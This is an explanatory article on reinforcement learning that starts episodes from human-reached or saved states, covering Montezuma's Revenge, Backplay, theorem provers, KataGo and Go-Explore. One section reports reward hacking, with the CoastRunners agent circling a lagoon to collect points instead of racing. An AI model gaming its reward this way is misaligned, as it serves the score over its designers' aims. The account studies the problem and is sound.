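# Starting exploration from human-reached states in games, robotics and language models

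## What does it mean to start learning from a state a human reached?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts in an environment, which might be a video game, a simulated robot arm, or a mathematics problem with an answer checker. The environment's state at each step is everything about it that affects what can happen next. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that picks the actions, and in current systems it is a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as the player dying, the clock running out, or the model giving its answer. Training consists of many episodes, and the policy is updated between them to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

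The agent maximises the return, the sum of the rewards over the rest of the episode. Later rewards usually count a little less: R₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A state one move short of the goal gives no reward itself but has a high value.

The formal definition of such a problem has one more part, which is easy to overlook: the start distribution, meaning the probabilities with which episodes begin in each state. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, a paper on training simulated robot arms, write it as p(s₀). Each episode begins with a draw from p, and the objective is the expected return averaged over those draws:

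J(π) = Σ p(s₀) · V(s₀),

where V(s₀) is the value of the starting state under policy π. Most trainers leave p as they find it. The game begins in its first room and the robot begins with an empty gripper, because that is where the task begins in normal use and testing (the original start). But p is a setting like any other, and a trainer can choose one for training and go back to the original start for the test. Starting from human-reached states means choosing a p that puts weight on situations a person has already got to.

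### Why random exploration fails

Starting from a state a human reached is meant to help with sparse rewards, which arrive only for rare events such as finishing the task. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and avoiding traps and opponents. An untrained agent presses buttons more or less at random. To reach the first key, it has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the probabilities of these five steps. If each step had a one in ten chance of success (an invented figure), the product would be one in a hundred thousand. In the actual game, uniformly random actions produce a reward about once in half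 a million steps. In general, if the first reward requires a precise sequence of N actions, the expected time to reach it by acting randomly grows exponentially with N.

Until the agent gets its first reward, it has nothing to learn from. An attempt that dies at the skull, three stages in, scores zero, the same as one that falls off the first ledge. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a post accompanying the work, divides the problem into finding a sequence of actions that leads to reward, and then remembering that sequence and adapting it to slightly different situations. The results suggested that finding the sequence was the harder part for games of this type.

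Rewarding the agent for visiting new states sometimes helps, but Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy problem where it can't. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the reward stays at −1 until the row matches a target pattern. A standard algorithm of the time solved the problem only up to 13 bits. At 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so even an agent that never visits the same one twice is extremely unlikely to reach the target.

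Language models run into the same wall. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, study models that get a reward of 1 for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. Common training algorithms sample a group of n rollouts (attempts by the current policy) and score each against the group average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/n) Σ rⱼ.

If all n attempts fail, every Aᵢ is zero, so the update is also zero and training for longer doesn't help. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, tried each problem in one widely used training set 32 times, it got at least one correct answer on fewer than half of them. Larger models easily solve many of the problems it failed, but each model has its own set of problems on which every attempt fails.

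### Beginning partway through

A demonstration is a recorded attempt at the task, stored as a sequence of states and sometimes the actions too. A reset puts the environment into a chosen state without anyone having to act to reach it. In a demonstration reset, the trainer loads a state from the recording and lets the current policy act from there. The policy receives the environment's ordinary reward and learns only from its own actions.

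In Montezuma's Revenge, starting from a human-reached state amounts to loading a saved game. Salimans and Chen first placed their agent in front of the key, with all five stages completed and one jump left. Once the agent could make the jump reliably, they moved the start back little by little through the recording of human play until the agent was playing from the beginning, a schedule called a reverse curriculum.

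In robotics, the method can be very simple. In one task, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a box and hold it at a target point in the air. Grasping the box is the hard part, because random movements almost never do it. They recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of all training episodes there. At the time, they could not train any policy for the task without this. They report in a footnote that they later succeeded without the recorded state by placing the target sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. Both methods provided easier cases to learn from.

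In mathematics, the saved state is a proof with its first lines written. *Towards Finding Longer Proofs* (Zombori, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2019) treats theorem proving as a one-person game in which the state includes the partial proof, each move is an inference, and the goal is to finish the proof. These games can be extremely long, and proving ((8+5)·8)·5 = 520 takes more than 16,000 steps in the paper's prover. When the system has a stored proof of a problem, it replays that proof up to a set number of steps from the end, and the policy continues from there. That number starts at one and increases as the policy succeeds.

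The stored proof in this system can also come from the policy itself. If the policy proves a problem that had no stored proof, or finds a shorter proof than the stored one, the system saves the new proof and uses it for later starts. A starting state can come from a person, the agent's own search or another model. The reset works the same way in each case, but the states are chosen differently. A human-reached state reflects a person's idea of where the task is going, while the states in a method such as Go-Explore, which saves and revisits places the agent has found, reflect whatever its search happened to reach. Qu and colleagues allow solutions from humans or from some other "oracle", so a method that people describe as human-guided may not use human solutions.

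### Resets, imitation and shaped rewards

People use demonstrations in several ways, and the results of one are easy to mistake for those of another. Imitation learning trains the policy to do what the person did. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, minimises the gap between the policy's action and the demonstrator's in each recorded state, Σ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖². A demonstration reset starts the policy from a state the person reached and adds no such term to the loss. Salimans and Chen run a short stretch of the person's actions through the network before each episode to fill the policy's memory, but they mask those steps so that they contribute nothing to the update. *Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a similar method independently in the same year, needs only the sequence of states, not the actions.

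An agent that only imitates a mediocre player will be mediocre at best, and it usually needs many demonstrations to handle situations slightly off the recorded path. An agent that starts from the player's positions can choose different actions from there, and may do better.

Demonstrations can also go into the training data. Many algorithms learn from a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), largely regardless of who produced them. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, combined all of these techniques to teach a simulated arm to stack blocks, using 100 demonstrations that people had recorded in virtual reality. They kept the demonstrations in a second store and drew on it at every update. They added a behaviour-cloning term, applied only where the agent estimated a higher value for the person's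 action than for the policy's. In one version, they also began some episodes from randomly chosen demonstration states. Success with that full version could not be credited to the resets alone, so they also trained the system without them.

A language model can likewise be fine-tuned on a written solution, which makes it more likely to produce that text, or be given the first part of the solution (a prefix) to continue. Qu and colleagues use prefixes this way and never use the human text as a training target. They report that a short prefix can make a hard problem solvable even when the full solution is poor training data.

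Shaped rewards help in a different way. The trainer adds rewards for partial progress, such as moving the gripper closer to the brick, which changes what the agent is trying to maximise. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that the best policy stays the best if every state s has a potential Φ(s) and the agent receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Without discounting, this is because an agent that goes round in a circle returns to the potential it started with and gains no extra reward. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment. Handmade shaping often lacks this guarantee, and it can also work badly in practice. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their method learned better from sparse rewards than from shaped ones.

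A demonstration reset changes the initial-state distribution p(s₀) and leaves the reward as written. This is a smaller intervention than altering the reward, but it still shifts the weight in the sum J(π) to other states. A network of limited capacity may get good at those states at the expense of the rest. Theorists have worked out in some detail the conditions under which the best policy stays the same after this shift.

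### What the method needs

The environment has to allow resets to the state the human reached. Simulators allow this, and Nair and colleagues list it as an additional assumption of their method. With a physical robot, a person or machine has to put the objects back. Salimans and Chen acknowledge that imitation learning generally needs less control over the environment than their technique does.

The recorded state also has to be complete. A photograph of an arm holding a box, for example, leaves out how fast everything is moving. MuJoCo is a physics simulator common in this research, and its manual, *Simulation*, lists positions, velocities, the internal activation of certain actuators (such as models of biological muscles), buffers of past control signals and the clock. Exact reproduction also requires the accelerations from the previous step, which the solver uses as its first guess. Leaving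 them out has a negligible effect on the physics at that moment, but in many systems small differences grow exponentially and the trajectories soon diverge. Atari emulators have a similar problem. According to the documentation page *Atari Environments*, one of the functions for copying a game's state leaves out the system state, so restoring that copy does not give an identical environment. An almost identical environment is often good enough for training, unless the missing information is what kept the box in the gripper.

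Resetting to a human-reached state is easy for a mathematics problem, because the state is just text: the question and the part of the solution already written can be pasted into the model's context. Resetting is harder when a model edits files or operates a website, because the transcript alone does not restore the files or the site.

Finally, starting near the end of a demonstration only helps if there is a reward near the end. Resnick and colleagues ask only for a "good enough" demonstration. Even failed ones can be useful when the goal can be changed. Nair and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations of a task where a robot arm had to slide a puck to a target. Only 7 succeeded, but their algorithm could also learn from the rest by relabelling the place where the puck had stopped as the goal.

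### When the reward itself is wrong

So far the reward has been rare but correct. When the reward is slightly wrong, an agent can score highly through behaviour its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where the agent was trained in the ordinary way, without human-reached states. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress round it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

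Even a more careful designer could not, in general, have written a reward without such a hole. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper that cites the boat, examines pairs of reward functions in which one represents what the designer wants and the other is the reward the agent receives. A pair is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the second while lowering the first. If every policy is possible, including those that act partly at random, a pair is unhackable only when one of the two functions is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. Useful unhackable pairs do exist if the set of policies is restricted. Whether an agent exploits a flawed reward therefore depends a lot on which policies training reaches, and the start distribution partly determines that.

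OpenAI suggested human demonstrations as a remedy, since nearly all people would try to finish the race and an agent that copied them would too. That argument applies to imitation, whereas an agent that only starts from a human racer's positions still collects points for targets, and nothing in the method makes it finish. It might spend its training out on the course, learn to race, and never come across the lagoon. But resets could also take an agent deeper into a game than it could get by itself, and so expose it to more places where raising the score doesn't serve the game's aim. Which effect is larger, and when, is in dispute.

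Starting from human-reached states may also limit what an agent discovers. Resnick and colleagues draw a maze in which the recorded path misses a shortcut near the original start. They expect an agent that trains along that path to have trouble doing better than one that always begins at the original start, because the second agent is more likely to find the shortcut. A policy trained from demonstrated states may end up competent only near the demonstrated path, or it may find fewer kinds of solution than it would have otherwise. However, Salimans and Chen report that their agent, trained from one person's recording, found ways to score that the demonstrator had not used.

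## How does an agent learn a game backwards from one demonstration?

Before anyone taught an agent Montezuma's Revenge backwards, Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, tried restarting it from points in a person's game. They saved 100 checkpoints, each a copy of the Atari console's memory, and loaded one at random whenever a training episode ended. They did the same for Private Eye, a game in which a detective drives around catching thieves. They expected at least some checkpoints to be close enough to a reward for the agent to reach it by pressing buttons at random. The agent could learn from those rewards and then gradually reach ones further away.

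Neither game penalizes standing still, and an agent that does nothing fills its store of past transitions with useless ones. Hosu and Rebedea therefore ended each training episode after 1,800 frames, or 30 seconds of play, so that the agent soon started from another checkpoint.

After 50 million frames, the agent averaged 379.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 177.1 for random button presses. In Private Eye it averaged 1,264.4, compared with −41. Hosu and Rebedea also tried adding 5.5 hours of recorded human play to the training data for Montezuma's Revenge. That agent scored 218 points, though it trained for only 15 million frames.

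All of these scores come from games that began at human checkpoints, a different 100 from those used in training. Random presses almost never score from the first room, so the random player probably got most of its 177 points because it started at checkpoints a person had reached. Hosu and Rebedea did not test whether their agent could play from the original start. Most of the Montezuma checkpoints also had no reward nearby, and the agent learns as little from an episode that begins far from any reward as from one that begins in the first room.

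### The backward algorithm

Salimans and Chen put the restarts in order. Their algorithm needs one recording of T steps, with the game state, the person's action and the reward at each step. A number τ, the reset point, marks the place in the recording where training currently begins. At first τ = T, the end of the recording. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Each of 1,024 parallel copies of the game picks a starting step τ* at random from a small window, {τ − D, …, τ}, which gives the agent some variety.
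2. The copy loads the state at τ* and fills the network's memory with the K recorded steps before it, which stay masked from the update.
3. The agent plays until the episode ends. The rollout counts as a success if the agent scored at least as much from τ* onwards as the person did: Σ rₜ ≥ Σ r̃ₜ, where both sums start at τ* and r̃ₜ are the person's rewards.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) updates the policy. If at least 20% of the rollouts succeeded, τ moves back by a fixed number of steps. Otherwise it stays where it is.

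Training ends when τ reaches zero and the agent is playing from the original start.

The test in the third step compares only points, so the agent can take a different route to collect them. The test gets harder as the start moves back, because there is more score left to earn. The pass mark is only 20%, so the start can move even while four out of five rollouts fall short. The agent keeps practising the later parts of the game whenever it survives long enough to reach them.

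Salimans and Chen recorded the demonstration themselves, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. They scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. They described themselves as novices, and experts playing without such tools have reported scores more than ten times higher. The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes. It mostly followed the recording but picked up more diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after a while, a feature they hadn't known about. The best earlier result in their comparison was 41,098, from an agent trained to reach the same states as a player in a YouTube video. Agents that explored from the original start, with a bonus for rarely visited states, had scored no more than 6,600.

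The agent trained for about 50 billion frames, a thousand times as many as Hosu and Rebedea's agent, on 128 graphics processors for two weeks. Because each run took so much computation, Salimans and Chen could not measure how consistently the method works. They wrote in the post accompanying the paper that results varied a lot between runs and that some runs on Montezuma's Revenge failed to converge. The score of 74,500 therefore shows what a successful run can achieve, but not how often runs succeed. The score also fell steeply when they added random errors to the agent's actions.

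One difficulty was deciding how random the agent's actions should be. PPO includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its choices. If the bonus is too large, the agent makes too many mistakes to match a score that takes 15 minutes of play when it starts from the beginning. If it is too small, the agent stops trying alternatives and stops learning. Salimans and Chen had to tune this carefully for Montezuma's Revenge. They found no settings that got the agent through the whole recording in Gravitar or Pitfall, two other Atari games.

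Salimans and Chen suggest another reason for those failures. An agent that starts earlier in the recording almost never reaches exactly the later states it has already practised from, partly because its actions are somewhat random and partly because it acts at a different frame rate from the recording. It therefore has to apply what it learned at one state to others that are nearly the same. This worked well in Montezuma's Revenge and much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall, where the picture may be harder to interpret. Salimans and Chen found those two games difficult to play themselves from the shrunken screen the agent sees. Larger networks helped the agent somewhat.

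### Backplay's timetable

Backplay, by Resnick and colleagues, moves the start back on a schedule set before training, without testing whether the agent can succeed from the current start. In the maze experiments, the agent started 0 to 3 steps from the end of the demonstration for the first 350 epochs (of 102,400 moves each). It then started 4 to 7 steps from the end, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63, for 350 epochs each. From epoch 1,750, every episode began at the original start.

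In these experiments, the path-finding algorithm A* produced the maze demonstrations and a game-playing program produced the others, so none of the states were reached by humans. The results are evidence about working backwards along a decent path, regardless of how it was found.

The mazes were 24 by 24 grids with 120 randomly placed walls. The agent received +1 for reaching the goal and −0.03 for each move, with a limit of 200 moves. Resnick and colleagues compared Backplay with three other ways to choose the agent's starting state: using the original start, drawing uniformly from all states in the demonstration, and reverse curriculum generation. Florensa and colleagues proposed reverse curriculum generation for robots in 2017. It needs no demonstration. It takes random walks outwards from the goal and keeps the starts that are neither too easy nor too hard. The table shows the results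 on 100 mazes after 2,000 epochs.

| Training starts | Demonstrations in this set of mazes | Found a shortest path | Within 5 steps of shortest | Average extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original start | all sets | 0% | 0% | – |
| Uniform | shortest path | 27% | 91% | 8.26 |
| Uniform | 5 steps too long | 51% | 98% | 2.04 |
| Uniform | 10 steps too long | 49% | 98% | 2.04 |
| Reverse curriculum generation | shortest path | 20% | 51% | 63.36 |
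| Reverse curriculum generation | 5 steps too long | 48% | 77% | 25.44 |
| Reverse curriculum generation | 10 steps too long | 49% | 69% | 39.75 |
| Backplay | shortest path | 31% | 100% | 0.64 |
| Backplay | 5 steps too long | 37% | 94% | 7.94 |
| Backplay | 10 steps too long | 54% | 99% | 0.37 |

The agents' apparently better results with worse demonstrations may be an artefact, because Resnick and colleagues kept the length of the demonstrations the same across the three sets. The mazes with wasteful demonstrations therefore have shorter solutions and are easier to solve perfectly. The table also makes the other methods look better relative to Backplay, because it gives their best runs, while Backplay's results were much the same across runs. In the mazes with shortest-path demonstrations, the timetable mostly saved time, since Backplay had a very high success rate by epoch 1,800 and uniform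 starts did well by about epoch 3,000.

Behavioural cloning reproduced the demonstrated paths perfectly. Resnick and colleagues then tried to improve the cloned agent by training it on the reward, but this failed every time, possibly because the agent had learned nothing about states off the path.

The second test was Pommerman, a four-player game based on Bomberman. The players start in separate corners of an 11 by 11 board, fenced in by walls, and use bombs to clear a way out and kill each other. At the end of a game, which could last up to 800 steps, the agent received +1 if it was the last survivor and −1 otherwise. Its three opponents were copies of a tree-search program that had won a recent competition, and the same program produced the demonstrations.

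With this sparse reward, agents that followed Backplay's timetable learned to beat the program. In the comparison with the largest gap, agents trained from uniform starts or from the original start learned nothing of note. After training on 100 maps, the Backplay agent won at least 80% of its games on about half of them. Resnick and colleagues also tried an imitation method, which won about 20% of its games, roughly what the program would win against three copies of itself. Backplay also worked when the agent started from positions of the player who had come second, though results varied more between runs.

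The agents that always began at the original start learned not to lay bombs, because a beginner who lays a bomb usually dies from it. Without bombs, a player can hardly win. An agent that starts near the end of a game that its predecessor went on to win has some chance of being rewarded before it learns to avoid bombs.

### Does the start need a schedule?

Both groups thought that order mattered in hard games, but they disagreed about how to set the pace. Resnick and colleagues at first moved the window only when the agent reached a certain success rate. They report that this "worked but was too slow", and that the agent didn't need a high success rate before moving on. They suspect that the agent benefits more from seeing enough states to get a rough idea of their value than from playing perfectly from any of them. In their experience, moving the window too slowly only wasted time, while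 moving it too quickly made training fail. Salimans and Chen also tried a predefined schedule, and found that adjusting the start to the agent's progress was crucial for Montezuma's Revenge. Neither group published figures for this comparison.

The two findings may be less opposed than they sound. Resnick and colleagues don't give the success rate they required, but Salimans and Chen's 20% threshold also moves the start back long before the agent succeeds reliably. The games also differ greatly in length. A Pommerman game lasts at most 800 steps, and the timetable divides it into seven windows. Fifteen minutes of Montezuma's Revenge is about 54,000 frames, and whoever set a timetable for it would have to guess in advance how long the agent needs to learn each obstacle. If the guess is too short for one hard jump, the start moves back to before the jump while the agent still can't make it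 reliably, and the agent stops reaching the part it has already learned.

Demonstration length probably also explains why uniform starts did well in the mazes. When the demonstration is a few dozen steps long, many random starts fall close to the goal. Resnick and colleagues calculate, in a simplified model, that uniform starts are slower than Backplay by a factor that grows with the distance to the goal. Salimans and Chen got no benefit from the demonstration without a backward schedule. Hosu and Rebedea did benefit from uniform starts, but they measured this with the agent starting from human checkpoints, whereas Salimans and Chen wanted an agent that could play the whole game from the beginning.

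The learning algorithm matters too. In *PBCS*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2020) trained a policy backwards along a path that their own program had found through a maze. They moved the start back one state at a time, and only after performance had stopped improving, but the method still could not reliably solve mazes larger than 2 by 2 cells. They attribute this to DDPG, the algorithm they used to train the policy, which becomes unstable in long training sessions. They then tried saving the policy as soon as it began to fail and training a new one to reach the point where the old one took over. The resulting chain of policies solved larger mazes.

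The robotics method in *DiscoDemo* (2026) requires a success rate much higher than 20%. It works backwards along 20 demonstrations at once, each with its own reset point, which moves back when nine of the last ten episodes started exactly there have succeeded. Most episodes begin at or near the reset point, because the probability of starting at a given step halves with each step beyond it. Once the policy can complete half of the demonstrations from their first state, all episodes switch to the original start. About 100 parallel simulations serve each demonstration, so collecting enough successful attempts doesn't take long, and a strict test may delay training less than it did for Resnick and colleagues.

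### Proofs from the last step back

Zombori and colleagues adapted both groups' backward schedules to theorem proving. Their prover, FLoP, uses one counter for all the training problems to set how many steps are left to the policy, and raises it when the success rate passes a threshold. They also tried a separate counter for each problem, but learning was more stable with the shared one. If the policy proves a problem that had no proof before, the counter returns to one so that the policy can learn the new proof from its end.

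The problems come from a simple theory of arithmetic in which 3 is written as s(s(s(0))), where s means "the successor of", so the proofs are long and repetitive. In testing, the policy had 100 attempts at each problem. After training on a single proof of 1·1 = 1, the system proved all 1,800 test problems of the kind 5·12 = 60. After training on one proof of 1·1·1 = 1, it proved 71% of a harder set, in which one side has three operations. In the hardest set, both sides of the equation are expressions to be worked out, and the system proved 37% after training on a single proof.

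Zombori and colleagues also compared the backward schedule with training the policy to copy the stored proofs. Copying the shortest possible proofs worked well and beat the backward schedule on the middle set, 85% to 76%. They then padded the proofs with valid but unnecessary steps. Copying the most padded proofs lowered success to 59% on the middle set and 52% on the easiest. The backward schedule still reached 76% and 98%, because a policy that chooses its own steps can find the shorter proof.

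On the hardest set, however, the schedule failed badly when the system had to find its own training proofs. With the schedule, the system solved 3% of the test problems. It solved 47% when it started every attempt at the beginning instead. Some training problems could be solved by a shortcut. One way to prove (1+1)+(2·2) = (0+2)+4 is to calculate both sides, which works for any true equation of this kind. A shorter way is to match 1+1 with 0+2 and 2·2 with 4, which only works when the matching parts happen to be equal. After reading the proofs, Zombori and colleagues concluded that the schedule had made the system better at finding and learning the short ones, and that the system had overfitted to them. The system had found the stored proofs itself, so the failure doesn't count against human proofs in particular. But it shows that practising backwards from a success that depends on a shortcut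 can make a policy worse at problems where the shortcut doesn't work.

### Go from human positions

A Go program that learns by self-play normally starts every game from an empty board and becomes very strong at the positions that come up in its own games. KataGo, an open-source program of this kind, played badly on problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyoron, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this problem the hardest ever composed. The developers gave KataGo a week of extra training on the problem, according to *Updates and a New Run*, a post by Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the project.

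About 70% of that week's self-play games started from positions in the problem. One in six of those games began at the problem's first position, and the rest began partway through variations from earlier human solutions or lines that KataGo itself had come to prefer. The developers never told the program which moves people thought best. They weighted the draw of starting positions so that each move number was about equally likely. Because variations branch as they go, almost all the positions lie near the end of the game, so a uniform draw would mostly have picked positions with hardly anything left to decide.

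KataGo came to play the problem well. It found most of the surprising moves that people had discovered, though it found one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also found apparent mistakes in some human side variations, and three new moves in the main line. The best line people had found ends with Black winning by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo evaluated the position as a win for White by 1 or 2. The developers regarded the week as an informal experiment and didn't train a second copy from the problem's first position alone, so nobody knows how much the human variations contributed.

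For ordinary Go, the benefit is smaller. In 2020, KataGo's developers trained some networks with 5% to 10% of the data coming from human and other outside positions. They used these positions as starting points for self-play or as hints that made the program look harder at a possible good move. In their release note, *Experimental Neural Nets*, they warn that these networks are not necessarily stronger and may even be slightly weaker against other versions of KataGo, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely occur in self-play. Their published ratings are consistent with this. One of the largest networks was rated 1,687 Elo (a measure of playing strength) after 117 days without outside data, and 1,690 about four weeks later. Later gains came from lowering the learning rate.

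KataGo's developers kept using outside data in the public training run that followed. They write in their project description that the data isn't needed for top-level play, but that it helps a little against some opponents and noticeably when people use the program to analyse human games. Those games contain positions that self-play doesn't produce. The run was still active in April 2026, when KataGo's training site announced a large new network.

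### Games and provers in 2025 and 2026

Hidden information makes restarts harder to use. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) designed their method for games such as StarCraft, where a player needs long sequences of precise control to reach a few strategic decisions. They start a share β of self-play games from recorded states, drawn uniformly, and the rest from the original start. They hope to use recordings of skilled people eventually, but in the experiments the recordings came from a scripted player with perfect control and random strategy.

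The test games were small card games, including a simple form of poker, modified so that players had to walk across a grid to the right square to make a move. They had no time to spare and forfeited the game if they didn't arrive in time. When the walk took 20 steps, self-play from the original start learned nothing useful in the bidding game Goofspiel, while agents that also started from recorded states kept improving. Choosing uniformly among the recorded states was enough here. Starting every game from a recorded state worked better than starting half of them there, probably because games from the original start nearly always ended in a forfeit.

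Starting from recorded states can give a player false beliefs. Suppose one player makes a secret choice and the other has to guess it. In real play, the right guess depends on how the first player tends to choose. If training games begin after the choice, the recording determines how often each option comes up, so the second player learns to guess well against whoever made the recording. Lanier and colleagues built a small game where this happens. When every game started from a recorded state, the agents settled on strategies that an opponent could exploit. The researchers fixed this by starting only half the games from recorded states and adding a flag to the agent's input that marks the type of start, so that the policy can learn a separate strategy for each. They saw little sign of the problem in the poker and Goofspiel tests.

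Other recent work on games restarts the learner from states it has reached itself. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, train agents for a card game in which a winning run takes several hundred decisions. In an early measurement, the boss fight in the last act accounted for 7% of one agent's decisions and 59% of its losses. Half of their training episodes restart from saved states, with more restarts for the kinds of situations where complete games more often end in defeat. Compared with spreading the restarts evenly, this raised one character's win rate by 3.6 percentage points on average but made no consistent difference for another.

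Counting losses can lead an agent to practise the wrong part of a game, as Chen and Xie show with an invented example. In a game with two stages, the agent survives the first 60% of the time and, if it gets there, the second 50% of the time. It loses 40% of its games in the first stage and 30% in the second, so the rule favours practising the first. But the chance of winning is the product, 0.6 × 0.5, so raising survival in the second stage by one percentage point adds 0.6 points to the win rate, compared with 0.5 points for the first.

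*Where It Breaks* (2026), which trains a vision-language model to play Pac-Man, found that a small change in the restart position could make the rest of the game much easier, so the difficulty of early training was hard to set. It therefore began episodes at the original start for most of the curriculum and restarted from states saved shortly before the agent died only in the last of seven stages. This is nearly the reverse of Salimans and Chen's order, in which the restarts come first and the original start last.

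Several recent theorem provers deal with sparse rewards without FLoP's backward schedule. They write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trains a model to write whole proofs from a theorem's statement. The model makes 32 attempts at each theorem and gets a reward only if Lean accepts the complete proof. *Aristotle* (2025) trains its model on proofs found by its own search. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) makes the reward less sparse by using Lean's checks of individual steps. *Seed-Prover* (2025) uses harder problems as training goes on and also gives the model easier variants of those it can't solve. Its training prompts sometimes include a hint, some lemmas that are already proved, or a whole proof in ordinary language, which the model can use when writing the formal proof.

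## What changes when the agent finds its own restart states?

The backward algorithm needs a recording of somebody succeeding at the task. Without one, a trainer can still begin episodes partway through the task, but has to search for the start states. Reverse curriculum generation searches outwards from the goal, and Go-Explore searches forwards from the original start.

### Outwards from the goal

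Starting near the goal is an old idea. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, names a method called "learning from easy missions" as one of the earliest examples. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, made the choice of starts automatic. They gave a simulated robot arm one example of the finished task, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg, and generated all the other starts from it. Each round of training has four steps:

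1. The simulator loads a state from the current list of starts, which at first contains only the goal, and the arm makes 50 random movements. This repeats until the system has collected 10,000 states, of which it keeps 200 at random.
2. The system adds 100 starts from earlier rounds, so that the policy doesn't forget them.
3. The policy trains on episodes that begin in these 300 states.
4. The system keeps the starts from which the policy succeeded in 10% to 90% of its attempts. The next round's random movements begin from those.

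The limits in the fourth step remove starts the policy has already mastered and starts from which it almost never gets a reward. Random movements are also a safer way to find neighbouring states than changing the joint angles directly. A tiny change to the angles of a seven-jointed arm can place it inside a nearby object, while any state the arm moves into is physically possible.

Florensa and colleagues tested whether the arm could put the ring on the peg, or turn a key in a lock, from any position within 40 cm. Ordinary training, with starts spread over that whole region, succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. The ring was already on the peg in about one in seven of the ring test states, so the policy had learned little more than the final push. The reverse curriculum succeeded from a wide range of distant starts, but it learned more slowly when it kept every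 start regardless of difficulty. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal, a common kind of shaped reward, considerably worsened results on the key task.

The method assumes that the simulator can load any state, and that random actions can lead from the goal to every start and back. Many assembly tasks meet the second condition, because an arm that can push a ring onto a peg can also pull it off. A robot that has to crack an egg can't work outwards from the cracked egg, because no sequence of movements makes it whole again. The search also spreads in all directions, so if the original start is far from the goal, the policy spends much of its training on states it would never pass through.

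### Detachment and derailment

Go-Explore doesn't need an example of success. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced it in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. At the time, the usual remedy for sparse rewards was a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. In *Go-Explore*, a fuller account by the same group, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suggest that this remedy often failed because of two problems they call detachment and derailment.

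They illustrate detachment with an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders into the east maze by chance, and explores all of it. The agent has already used up the bonuses along the path to the unexplored half of the west maze, so it has no incentive to go back, and its network has probably forgotten the way.

In derailment, the agent has an incentive to return to a promising state but can't get there. Training mixes random actions into the policy's behaviour, and one wrong action can ruin a precise route. If one action in a hundred is random and the route takes 500 exact actions, the agent completes it in fewer than one attempt in a hundred (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). Less randomness makes returning easier, but then the agent hardly explores once it arrives. Salimans and Chen had the same trouble when they tuned their agent's entropy bonus.

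### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore deals with detachment by keeping an archive of the places it has reached, and with derailment by returning to them without random actions. An Atari game has too many distinct frames to store, so the program groups similar ones into cells. The 2019 version shrinks each frame to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness, and frames that look the same after shrinking belong to the same cell. For each cell, the archive stores a saved game, the actions that led there from the original start, the score so far and the number of steps.

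The archive begins with only the original start. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell at random, usually giving more weight to cells it has visited less. In the 2021 version of the method, the basic weight is W = 1/√(C + 1), where C counts how many earlier bursts of exploration passed through the cell.
2. It loads the saved game for that cell.
3. It takes 100 random actions. Each has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, so the character tends to keep going in one direction.
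4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route and saved game replace the old ones.

This phase uses no neural network. It produces lists of actions that work only if the game unfolds exactly as it did before. In a second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues therefore train a network with the backward algorithm, using the best routes from the archive in place of a human recording. They add randomness to the game during training so that the network learns to cope with it.

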